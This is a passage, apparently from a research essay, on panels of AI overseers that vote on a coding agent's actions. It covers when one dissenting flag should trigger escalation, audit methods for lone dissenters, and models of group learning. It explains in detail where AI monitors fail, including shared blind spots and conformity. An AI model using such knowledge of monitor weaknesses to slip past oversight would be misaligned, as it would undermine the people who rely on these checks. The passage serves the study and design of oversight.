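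A lone flag is now right 1.6% of the time instead of 0.4%, for the same reason that lone dissenters in the example with hard items were right more often than independence predicts. Acting on one flag is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 63 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 250 times. A company that assumed independence when setting its threshold would wrongly ignore lone flags when a miss is between about 63 and 250 times as bad.

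### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a lower threshold on real AI judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a *minority veto*, which treated feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

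That is a modest improvement. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, the veto would catch about 23 invalid ones and reject about 42 valid ones. Lowering the threshold to a single judge would not have solved the problem. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by every judge, so no voting threshold could have caught it. The 14 judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of the valid feedback, so a one-judge veto could have rejected up to 42% of it.

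Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error in these estimates was 4.8 percentage points with majority voting and 2.8 with the minority veto. They got it down to 1.2 with a regression that corrects for each judge's leniency. If g is the true share of valid feedback, and a judge accepts a share t of valid feedback and rejects a share s of invalid feedback, the judge will call this share valid:

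gt + (1 − g)(1 − s)

For example, a judge might accept 97% of valid feedback but reject only 20% of invalid feedback. If it calls 95% of a model's feedback valid, the true share is about 88%. The regression fits these rates for all the judges at once, using human labels for some of the models. Its largest error was 15.8 points with no labels, matched the veto's with one labeled model, and fell to 1.2 points with five.

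The regression is a good way to choose a model, but it can't stop a bad code change, because it corrects the total without identifying which items are bad. The veto's 2.8 points also makes it look better at stopping bad changes than it is, because its errors largely cancel out in the total. In the example of 1,000 pieces, it would miss 52 invalid ones and reject 42 valid ones. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of judges, and another task might well need a different number.

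Their results also show that a company has to decide what a missing verdict means. Before repairs, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. A majority rule that requires eight approvals treats a missing verdict as a flag, while a veto that requires four flags treats it as an approval. Missing verdicts raised the majority rule's largest error to 14.8 points and barely affected the veto. But for a safeguard, treating a failed check as an approval seems risky, especially since Shu's judges gave more unreadable answers on disputed code. It would be safer to run the overseer again and escalate the item if that fails.

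### Escalating an item instead of blocking it

A one-flag rule can send each flagged action to an engineer instead of blocking it, which makes a false alarm much less disruptive. If every flag blocked an action, 1,646 false alarms would probably bring work to a halt.

Suppose that a violation costs $10,000, wrongly blocking a good action costs $500, and an engineer can settle any case in ten minutes for $20. Approving an action then costs $10,000 × q on average, blocking it costs $500 × (1 − q), and escalating it costs $20 either way. Escalating is cheaper than approving when q is above 0.2%, and blocking is cheaper than escalating only when q is above 96%. In the example with nine independent overseers, the company should escalate actions with one, two or three flags and block those with four or more.

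If no engineer were available, the company could only approve or block, and the threshold for blocking would be 4.8%. It should then block actions with two flags and approve those with one. A single flag is therefore worth acting on here only because the company can escalate to an engineer.

### Too many alarms

Escalation still takes time. If all nine overseers can see every violation, the panel would produce about 1,520 lone flags. Checking them would take about 250 hours, cost $30,000 and find six violations that would have cost $60,000. If half the violations are visible to only one overseer, about the same amount of checking would find 24 violations that would have cost $240,000. But if each violation cost only $1,000, checking every lone flag would lose money in both cases, and the objection would be correct.

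The calculation also assumes that engineers never make mistakes. An engineer who sees 250 false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully, and Anthropic has described reviewers who dismissed correct flags as false positives. If a company has time for only 500 checks, it should start with the roughly 200 actions that have two or more flags and use the rest on a random sample of lone flags. The sample will miss most of the violations behind lone flags, but over several batches it will show how often lone flags are right, and so whether checking more of them is worth the money.

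Lowering the threshold may also produce more false alarms on real panels than in this example. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examined a panel of seven AI judges of computer code. The share of correct code that the panel rejected rose from 7.5% to 33.7% when the vote was nearly split, partly because the panel had more strict judges than lenient ones. Letting fewer flags decide would make such a panel reject even more correct code.

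*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a similar trade-off in fact-checking, where three judges decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted. When one "conflicting" verdict was enough to decide, the panel recognized 89% of the conflicting cases. But its accuracy on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted was 67%, compared with 78% for a single judge.

Researchers who use AI to check mathematical proofs often let one objection decide, since a single real error can invalidate a proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) checks a proof as a whole, then in halves and smaller parts, and rejects it as soon as any check finds an error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) notes that extra runs can add objections but never remove them, so the method tends to reject more good proofs as well as more bad ones. One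 way to reduce false alarms without silencing dissenters is to check the objection before anyone reviews the whole item.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a second step. One model searches a solution for possible errors, and another then judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Judging a specific error was much easier than judging a whole solution. With both methods limited to rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, the two-step method caught 70% of invalid solutions on one set of competition problems, compared with 38% for voting. On a set of research problems, it caught 58%, compared with 36% for voting.

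In that study, experts reviewed the solutions that passed, so catching more invalid ones beforehand spared them an average of 46% of their reviews of invalid solutions. A company could use the same step on flagged code changes. If the ninth overseer names the line and explains how a user could skip the permission check, a second model can examine that claim, and an engineer needs to look only if the second model doesn't reject it. But a second model with the same blind spot as the other eight overseers might reject a correct objection, so engineers should also check a sample of the rejected ones.

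Using more varied evidence can also help. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested AI monitors that approved payments. At equal safety, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

### One faulty overseer

A one-flag rule also lets any single overseer disrupt the company's work. If one of the nine breaks and flags everything, a company that blocks on one flag will stop all 10,000 actions, and one that escalates will send them all to its engineers. The two-flag rule tolerates this fault better. With one overseer always flagging, a flag from any of the other eight is enough to trigger the rule. This would produce about 1,480 false alarms instead of 130, but the company could keep working.

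This fault is easy to notice, because each working overseer in the example flags only about 2.4% of actions. The company could limit how many lone flags each overseer can escalate in a day, and have an engineer check a few when an overseer reaches the limit. If those flags are wrong, the company can ignore that overseer's lone flags until someone fixes the fault. If they are right, the agent may have started doing something new that the other eight overseers can't detect, and the company should raise the limit.

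## Telling a correct dissenter from a mistaken one

An engineer who has time to check only some of the lone flags needs a way to pick the ones most likely to be right. The vote count helps little, because a correct dissenter and a mistaken one produce the same eight-to-one split. Better evidence might come from the dissenter's confidence, how the overseers argue, or a check outside the panel.

Confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but it may not help much in telling correct dissenters from mistaken ones. On the panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies that Carro and colleagues tested, outvoted judges that started with a true belief reported an average confidence of 81.5 out of 100, and those that started with a false belief reported 78.7, a gap too small to tell them apart. The judges that started with true beliefs gave in more often, 29.3% of the time against 21.1%, though that difference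 could be due to chance.

### Minority Sentinel

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked through records of debates between models for evidence of whether a dissenter was correct. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, first separately and then over two rounds of debate. In each round, each model had to state whether it had changed its answer and why.

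After the debate, the models still disagreed two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone model was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect rule for when to side with the lone model would have raised this to 84.3%, but no higher, because no model ended with the right answer on the remaining 275 or so questions. By He and colleagues' count, the majority was right on 74.5% of the split questions, almost exactly its overall rate, so a split alone did not indicate that the majority was more likely to be wrong.

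Minority Sentinel turns each split debate into 22 numbers. Ten describe how the models behaved, such as whether the lone model kept its answer throughout, how often each side introduced new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the models gave at the start. GPT-4o produces the last eight by reading both sides' reasoning without seeing the correct answer. It scores each side from 1 to 5, notes whether the lone model found an error in the majority's logic, and counts the models that switched sides without a real reason.

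A classifier then estimates the probability that the lone model is right. It consists of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests on the 22 numbers, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. He and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the splits and tested it on the rest, rotating until every split had been tested. If the estimated probability exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the majority's answer with the lone model's.

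| Rule for two-to-one splits | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the majority's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always side with the lone model | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Simpler classifier (logistic regression) | 24 | 12 | +0.68 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The classifier reversed only 48 majorities, and 39 of those reversals (81%) were right. But 136 of the 175 suppressed correct answers (78%) stayed suppressed.

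He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's poor performance as an arbiter to blind spots it shares with the debaters. That may be part of the reason, but 43% of its reversals were right, compared with 25.5% for reversing splits at random. It lost accuracy mostly because it reversed too many majorities, and it had no threshold like the classifier's. An arbiter that reversed only the cases it was surest about might have been more accurate than the majority vote.

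The ranking also depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If leaving a wrong majority in place were more than about 2.7 times as harmful as overturning a right one, GPT-4o, with 70 fixes, would be better than the classifier, with 39, even though it overturns more right majorities. Above about four times, always siding with the lone model would be better still. The classifier could also use a lower threshold in that case. A rule that reverses 48 of 686 votes is probably far too cautious for a company guarding against serious violations.

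### How solid the gain is

The results vary a lot by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Splits | Lone model right | Fixed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 96 | 33 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 253 | 115 | 54 | 3 | 2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 137 | 76 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and technology) | 726 | 236 | 49 | 16 | 7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 210 | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
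| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 332 | 150 | 21 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier worked best on mathematics, where a lone model can point to a specific arithmetic mistake. It helped little on common-sense questions, where several answers can sound reasonable, even though the lone model was right in nearly half of those disagreements.

He and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. However, for each benchmark they chose the threshold that gave the largest gain on the same predictions they used to report the results. A threshold chosen this way will almost never show a loss. They acknowledge that some of the gains may come from lucky thresholds, especially on small sets such as ARC-Challenge.

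With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.08 points, or about 19 more correct answers. That threshold was also chosen with hindsight, but every value from 0.61 to 0.95 gave some gain, so the debates probably contain information about who is right.

The classifier doesn't depend heavily on input from GPT-4o. Without the eight numbers from GPT-4o, it still fixed 32 wrong answers and lost seven correct ones, for a gain of 1.43 points. Without the ten numbers that describe the models' behavior, it fixed 35 but lost 15.

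Behavior can also mislead, because persistence is one of the signs the classifier looks for, and a model may persist because it is right or because it was instructed to. GPT-4o-mini was the lone model in six of the nine wrong reversals, and its instructions told it to act as a skeptical auditor and change its answer only if it found a genuine error in its own logic. A company that changed its overseers' instructions would need to retrain the classifier, and would also need several hundred splits from its own work that engineers had already settled.

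### Auditing the point where the reasoning parts

Minority Sentinel mostly measures how the models argued. AgentAuditor, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, examines what they argued about. It works as follows:

1. It cuts each model's written reasoning into short steps, each containing one fact, inference or calculation.
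2. It builds a tree by adding the models' reasoning one step at a time. If a new step means nearly the same as one already at that point in the tree, the two merge. Otherwise, the new step starts a branch.
3. At each fork, it collects the shared steps leading up to the fork and the next few steps along each branch.
4. A language model, the auditor, picks the branch with the better facts, logic and assumptions, and with the closest fit to the question.
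5. The system follows that branch to the next fork, and so on until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches alive and compare their answers at the end.

In one example, three models work out how many pizzas to buy. One adds up slices from pizzas cut into different numbers of slices, and another counts an extra person. Each solution reads well as a whole, but the mistakes stand out when the auditor compares the steps where the solutions differ.

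Yang and colleagues also train the auditor on pairs of branches from questions with known answers, rewarding it for choosing the branch that leads to the correct answer. The training set includes cases where the majority was wrong and cases where it was right. If the set included only cases where the majority was wrong, the auditor could score well by always choosing the less popular branch.

In tests with three small models at a time, AgentAuditor beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 points across four debate systems and four benchmarks. The gain was smaller with better models. On grade-school mathematics, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which left few errors to fix.

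Yang and colleagues also report how often each method reached the right answer when the majority had it and when only a minority did:

| | Mathematics (GSM8K), majority right | Mathematics (GSM8K), minority right | Competition (AMC), majority right | Competition (AMC), minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Model that judges whole solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |

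The competition figures may rest on very few questions, since they match 11 out of 12 and 9 out of 11. The GSM8K result is more striking because AgentAuditor rescued about two thirds of the correct minorities while overturning fewer than 3% of the correct majorities.

If an auditor did as well on code changes, it could make lone flags much more useful. In the earlier example, where only one overseer could see half of the violations, a lone flag was right 1.6% of the time. An auditor with the GSM8K rates would uphold about 65% of the correct flags and 3% of the wrong ones, so a flag it upheld would be right about 28% of the time. The company would do far fewer checks but lose a third of the correct flags. However, code review may well be harder to audit than school arithmetic, and the GSM8K auditor had trained on the same kind of problems it was tested on.

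On factual questions, the auditor was much worse at telling correct dissenters from mistaken ones. It raised accuracy from 29.8% to 34.2% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, and from 59.9% to 63.4% on TriviaQA. But when it overruled the majority, its choice was right only 26% of the time on MuSiQue and 39% on TriviaQA. Accuracy still rose because about 63% of all reversals on MuSiQue and 49% on TriviaQA replaced one wrong answer with another, which didn't lower accuracy. Overseers that can only approve or flag have no second wrong answer to switch to, so every wrong reversal turns a correct decision into an incorrect one.

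None of the three models had found the right answer on 83% of the MuSiQue questions and 76% of the TriviaQA questions that the majority got wrong, so those questions had no correct dissenter to identify. When at least one model was right, AgentAuditor corrected 65% of the majority's errors on MuSiQue and 48% on TriviaQA.

Even so, these results count against He and colleagues' view that a language model makes a poor arbiter because it shares the debaters' blind spots. AgentAuditor's auditor generally came from the same model family as the debaters, yet it did well when it had to compare a few specific steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) also found a benefit from examining specific claims. When panels of jurors looked for defects in written reasoning, majority voting caught only 38% to 63% of the defects. On five of six panels, a moderated discussion of the jurors' individual claims balanced misses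 and false alarms better than accepting every claim did.

### Knowing whether the first answer was right

A company could try to stop correct dissenters from giving in, rather than trying to recover their verdicts after the vote. A filter would let overseers change wrong verdicts but block changes to correct ones. Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that such a filter faces a basic limit.

A change of answer is harmful if the first answer was right and potentially helpful if it was wrong. Telling harmful changes from potentially helpful ones is therefore the same task as judging whether the first answer was right. A filter that uses only signals from the model itself is limited by how well those signals show whether the first answer was right.

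In Hu's example, a model correctly said that an ice cube melts because heat flows from the hand to the ice, but switched its answer when three peers chose the reverse. To block that switch, a filter would have to detect that the original answer was correct.

Hu had models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed them how many peers had chosen another answer. Hu used the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave to possible answers and their internal activity to predict whether the first answer was right. Hu measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

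Across six model families, the best signal scored between 0.64 and 0.89, with little improvement from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46, which made them no help. A filter based on confidence blocked about 95% of the harmful changes, but also most of the helpful ones. Hu also altered the models' internal activity to raise or lower their trust in their first answers. At moderate strengths, this affected harmful and helpful changes nearly equally.

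These scores matter more when models influence one another. In Hu's simulation of groups where wrong members initially outnumber correct ones by at least four to one, 41% of groups still settled on a confident wrong answer with a filter scoring 0.89. The filter had to score about 0.96 to prevent nearly all such failures.

The identity is hard to dispute, but the measured ceiling is less certain. Hu notes that the scores are lower bounds, because a better method might extract more from the same signals. The models were also small or fairly old, and newer models' signals may better predict whether their answers are correct. The limit applies only to one model's signals about its own answer. Minority Sentinel, which compares several models' arguments, scored 0.957 on GSM8K, where Hu's best score was 0.85. This is weak evidence that comparing arguments adds information, because the two studies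 used different models and Minority Sentinel's score rests on only 16 correct minorities.

Hu advises adding information before a model reconsiders. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers all agreed on a wrong answer as when their peers were divided. A company that wants its overseers to discuss a code change might therefore avoid showing the lone dissenter a tally of eight approvals.

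### Why one debate stayed split and another did not

After two rounds of debate, 39% of the panels studied by He and colleagues were still split, compared with 1.4% of Shu's. Minority Sentinel and AgentAuditor both work only on panels that still disagree, so their usefulness depends on which result is more typical.

Instructions are one likely reason for the gap. In the study by He and colleagues, each model had a role, and all three received the instruction "Do NOT change your answer just because others disagree". Shu's judges had no roles. But in Hao and colleagues' experiment, telling agents to be more independent had only a small effect, so instructions may not explain the whole gap.

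The tasks differed too. Shu's judges chose between two verdicts, so a dissenter who switched could only join the majority, whereas most questions in He and colleagues' study offered more than two answers. Shu's main results also leave out much of the disputed code. Still, Shu's judges converged almost as completely on mathematics problems as on code.

Panel size is a weaker explanation. A dissenter on a panel of seven may face six opponents instead of two, which could add pressure to conform. But agreement should be easier to reach among three models than among seven. Shu also found the same convergence among every group of three, five or six judges from the panel, although Shu probably recounted debates in which all seven took part.

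Some of He and colleagues' splits may not have been real disagreements. On GSM8K, their three models split on 76 of 137 questions and the majority was right only 70.8% of the time, whereas a single small Qwen model scored about 91% on that benchmark in Yang and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues' questions may have been unusually hard, or their software may have misread some answers. If it treated two ways of writing the same number as different answers, debate could not have removed the split. Their models' output was also more random than that of Shu's judges. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so a company should measure how much dissent survives on its own panel before relying on a tool that needs dissent.

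### What outside checks can verify

An outside check avoids Hu's limit because it adds information the overseers don't have. Some kinds of check can settle more than others.

Running code can prove that it has a flaw but can rarely prove that it has none. Shu's outside check ran a fifth of each program's tests. A failure always meant the program was wrong, but a program could pass because the check had missed the bug. When Shu let the check overrule any decision made after the debate, instead of using it to replace one judge's vote, only one reversal in three was correct.

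So a company should treat the two results differently. In the running case, an engineer could write a test that logs in as a user without permission and tries to reach the protected page. If the test reaches the page, the ninth overseer is right, whatever the other eight decided. If it doesn't, the test has ruled out only that route, and the flag may still be correct.

Retrieved records can settle whether a claim matches a trusted source. *JuryProbe* tested three small models on factual claims, some of which had a number changed. The majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims without references and none with trusted references. Giving the models references only when they disagreed still let through 20.1% of the false claims, because all three models had accepted those claims.

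A poor search makes this check much less useful. On scientific claims, a simple keyword search cut the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to about 2%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to about 30%. References can even make judgments worse when the error lies within the claim itself. Judges accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims without references and 13.8% with them, perhaps because they concentrated on matching the claim to the source. For the code change, a written access policy could show that the page requires a permission check, but not whether the new line skips it.

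*Cherry-pick Override* also shows that checking only disputed items misses some errors. A panel of three judges wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence in 27 cases. In 13 of them, a dissenter had noticed the conflict, but in the other 14 all three judges made the same mistake.

A human reviewer can ask what a change is for, look at files the overseers never saw and decide whether an unusual line is deliberate. But people also make mistakes, particularly outside their own field. In a study by Carro and colleagues, people who read AI debates on unfamiliar topics were right 61% of the time. Judgments rated at 85 or more out of 100 for confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were rated that high. Confidence was more informative for these people than for the outvoted Claude judges.

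The arguments reviewers read may also affect their accuracy. Reading both sides of a debate made participants more accurate, but when a single AI argued for one answer, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. An engineer reviewing the permission check should probably read the ninth overseer's objection alongside the best argument for approval, and then run the code.

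## What models of inquiry say about keeping minority views alive

An engineer who settles a disputed flag also learns something about the overseer that raised it. Over months, these results influence which overseers a company trusts and which flags it checks. Philosophers and social scientists have modeled groups that learn this way, mostly with scientists in mind. Several of their models show how a group can permanently lose a correct minority view.

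### When a wider spread of estimates helps

A common argument for keeping different views in a group rests on a piece of algebra that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose n people estimate a number whose true value is θ. If sᵢ is person i's estimate and c is the average estimate, then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the estimates.

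For example, suppose 10 of an agent's last 100 code changes were bad, and three overseers estimate that number. The table shows three possible sets of estimates:

| Estimates | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 14, 14, 5 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| 14, 14, 32 | 172 | 72 | 100 |

A wider spread of estimates makes the group more accurate only if the spread grows by more than the average individual error does. Replacing the third 14 with a 5 makes the group much more accurate. The 5 is further from the truth than 14 but errs in the opposite direction, so the change adds 18 to the spread and only 3 to the average error. Replacing the 5 with a 32 then makes the group much less accurate, because it adds 54 to the spread but 153 to the average error.

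In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) points out that both quantities depend on the same estimates, so changing one generally changes the other. He criticizes a lecture in which Page said that crowds go badly wrong when like-minded people are all mistaken. The equation doesn't imply this, since a group can be both very wrong and very divided, as in the last row. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets the point right in a book, where he warns against picking the most diverse group regardless of accuracy.

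According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), part of the result also holds under many other measures of error, with the average still having a lower expected error than a randomly chosen estimate.

The theorem is of little use for yes-or-no verdicts, however. If a flag counts as 1 and an approval as 0, an eight-to-one vote has a spread of about 0.099 whichever side is right, so a company that measured only the spread could not tell whether the dissenter was correct. The squared error of the vote share, by contrast, is 0.012 if the dissenter is wrong and 0.79 if the dissenter is right.

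### Giving up on the better option too soon

Groups that learn over time also have to choose what to investigate next. In an example from Zollman (2007), *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two researchers try it.

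Both get disappointing results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. After all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now prefers the new treatment, so they stop testing it, and they learn nothing more about it by using the old one. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have been about 56%, and they would have kept testing. With these numbers, two disappointing results in a row happen 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

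The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, works as follows:

1. Each agent starts with a random estimate of the chance that the new option is better.
2. It uses whichever option it currently thinks is better.
3. It sees its own results and those of the agents it has links to.
4. It updates its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.
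5. The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have all gone back to the old option or are all almost certain that the new one is better.

Zollman compared a *cycle*, where each agent sees the results of two neighbors, with a *complete network*, where each agent sees everyone's results. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle found the better option more often, but the complete network was much faster. A run of bad luck in a cycle reaches only the neighbors, rather than everyone at once as in a complete network, so agents elsewhere may keep testing long enough for better results to arrive.

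When the correct minority was down to one agent out of six still using the better option, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable sparse network to have no agents using it a round later.

### How often sharing less helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that sparse networks help only in a small range of conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten agents each running 1,000 trials per round, the sparse cycle network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option's success rate was 51%, and vanished at 52.5%.

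Larger groups also had less to gain from using a cycle instead of a complete network. With 100 agents and the original success rates, the complete network found the better option 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%. But the complete network took an average of 20 rounds, and the cycle took 1,977.

The effect was strongest when groups were small, each agent collected little data and the options were hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues note that it seems odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They suggest requiring more data before the group rejects an option, or having some agents keep exploring options that look worse. Either approach seems better for a company than permanently isolating its overseers from one another.

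Zollman's agents learn more slowly when they are isolated, but a company can hide the overseers' verdicts from one another for a few seconds and then see all of them. The case for a blind first vote therefore doesn't depend on his result.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, slow-changing habits and even garbled messages can all help groups by keeping different views alive for a while. But the disagreement has to end eventually, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* cautions that the same mechanisms can do harm by stopping a community from settling quickly on a successful theory.

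### When a company stops checking lone flags

Zollman's model closely fits the company's choice of whether to check lone flags. Ignoring them is like using the old treatment, because the company learns nothing about whether the flags were right.

In the earlier example where only one overseer could see half of the violations, 1.6% of lone flags were right. If the company checked 100 of them and stopped if none were right, it would have about a 20% chance (0.984¹⁰⁰) of giving up on flags that may well be worth checking. If only 0.4% of lone flags were right, as when all nine overseers could see every violation, the chance of finding no correct flags would be 67%. That result is only about 3.4 times as likely in the second case as in the first, so it is weak evidence for stopping.

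If 1.6% of the flags were right, 500 checks would find eight violations on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 0.03%. At the earlier price of $20 a check, the 500 checks would cost $10,000, the same as one missed violation in that example.

Zollman's agents automatically see the result of whatever they try, but a panel sees one only if somebody checks the item. So even if the company decides that lone flags are not worth checking routinely, it should keep checking a small random sample of them. Otherwise, it would have no way to learn that the decision was a mistake, or that the agent had since started making errors that only the dissenter can see.

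### Discounting those who disagree

Shared evidence is useful only if agents believe it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) describes a model in which agents again choose between two options and everyone sees every result, but each agent gives less weight to results from agents whose beliefs differ from its own. This is often reasonable. A doctor, for example, has good reason to be wary of data from a known quack.

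Let d be the gap between two agents' beliefs, and let m control how quickly trust falls as the gap widens. In the basic version of the model, the formula for updating beliefs simplifies to

new belief = w × (belief if the agent fully trusted the result) + (1 − w) × old belief

where w = 1 − md, or 0 if that is negative. If m is 2, agents whose beliefs are at least 0.5 apart ignore each other completely.

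Suppose m is 2. The old option succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%, but the agents know only that the new option's success rate is either 60% or 40%. One agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the new option is better, and another puts it at 20%. The first agent tries the new option ten times and succeeds seven times, which raises its estimate to 88%.

If the second agent fully trusted this result, its belief would rise to 56% and it would start trying the new option itself. But the gap between the two agents' beliefs was 0.4, so w is 0.2 and the second agent's belief rises only to 27%. Both agents moved toward the truth, but the first moved much further, which widened the gap to 0.61. The second agent will now ignore everything the first reports unless a run of bad luck makes the first less confident.

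O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents. Across all settings, 50% of runs ended in a lasting split, 40% in agreement on the better option and 10% in agreement on the worse one. They caution that these percentages depend on the settings they chose. Without discounting, every group eventually agreed, usually on the better option. With discounting at m = 1, every group still agreed but took two to three times as long on average. Higher values of m left more agents with the wrong belief.

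These simulations make distrust look worse than it often is, because every agent reported honest, reliable data. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that ignoring biased sources can help, and give the example of misleading research that tobacco companies promoted.

Like a reputation weight, their discount reduces a source's influence, but it depends on what the source believes now rather than on its record. An outcome-based score is closer to another model they describe, in which agents learned from past successes whom to consult and often did very well.

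An agreement-based score is more like the harmful discount, but it would probably fail differently. In the polarization model, the agents who favor the better option keep using it, whatever the others think. A panel decides every verdict with one set of weights, so an overseer that often disagrees loses influence, and the panel would probably make a confident wrong decision rather than stay split.

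O'Connor and Weatherall also suggest distrusting sources whose evidence persistently differs from that of most others, which they think may protect a community without dividing it. This is sensible if most sources are honest and err independently. But in the earlier example of four identical overseers and one better one, it would mean distrusting the better overseer, because its evidence persistently differs from the others'.

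Distrust can also link beliefs about unrelated questions. In the multi-question model in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018), agents who mistrusted those with different beliefs formed factions that disagreed on many questions at once. If overseers learned from one another in this way, their errors could become correlated even on unrelated kinds of code change.

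### Diverse groups and the best individuals

So far, the agents have differed only in what they believe and whose results they see. Hong and Page studied agents that search in different ways for their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value from 0 to 100. Each agent had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tried them in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none of the three did.

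In a group, each agent started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when nobody could find an improvement. Hong and Page compared the agents that did best alone with agents picked at random. The results are averages over 50 trials:

| Group size | Largest step | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

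The random groups won every comparison. Hong and Page explain that the best agents tended to use similar steps and so got stuck at the same points. But choosing at random also gave up little ability, because the agents were nearly equal. In one run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that they summarized as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that whenever one agent gets stuck, another can find an improvement, and that a single agent is the best on average.

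Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) objected that the theorem does little more than restate these assumptions. Its random group is so large that it almost certainly contains every kind of agent, so it always finds the best solution. Its group of top performers consists of copies of the best agent, which by assumption sometimes fails. With six kinds of agent, for example, the theorem might compare 50 random agents with the best 50 out of 10,000. An employer cannot hire 50 clones of one applicant, so Thompson concluded that the theorem is irrelevant to real hiring.

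This part of the objection is weaker for AI overseers, because a company can run 50 copies of its best model. The theorem's conclusion is a fair warning against doing so, even if it is obvious. Chen's comparison of three different models with three answers from the best one also supports that warning.

Thompson's objection to the simulation is harder to answer. If diversity caused the random groups' success, the most diverse groups should do even better. Thompson reran the simulation with groups that scored the maximum on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and all of them did worse than the median random group. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models don't reliably show when.

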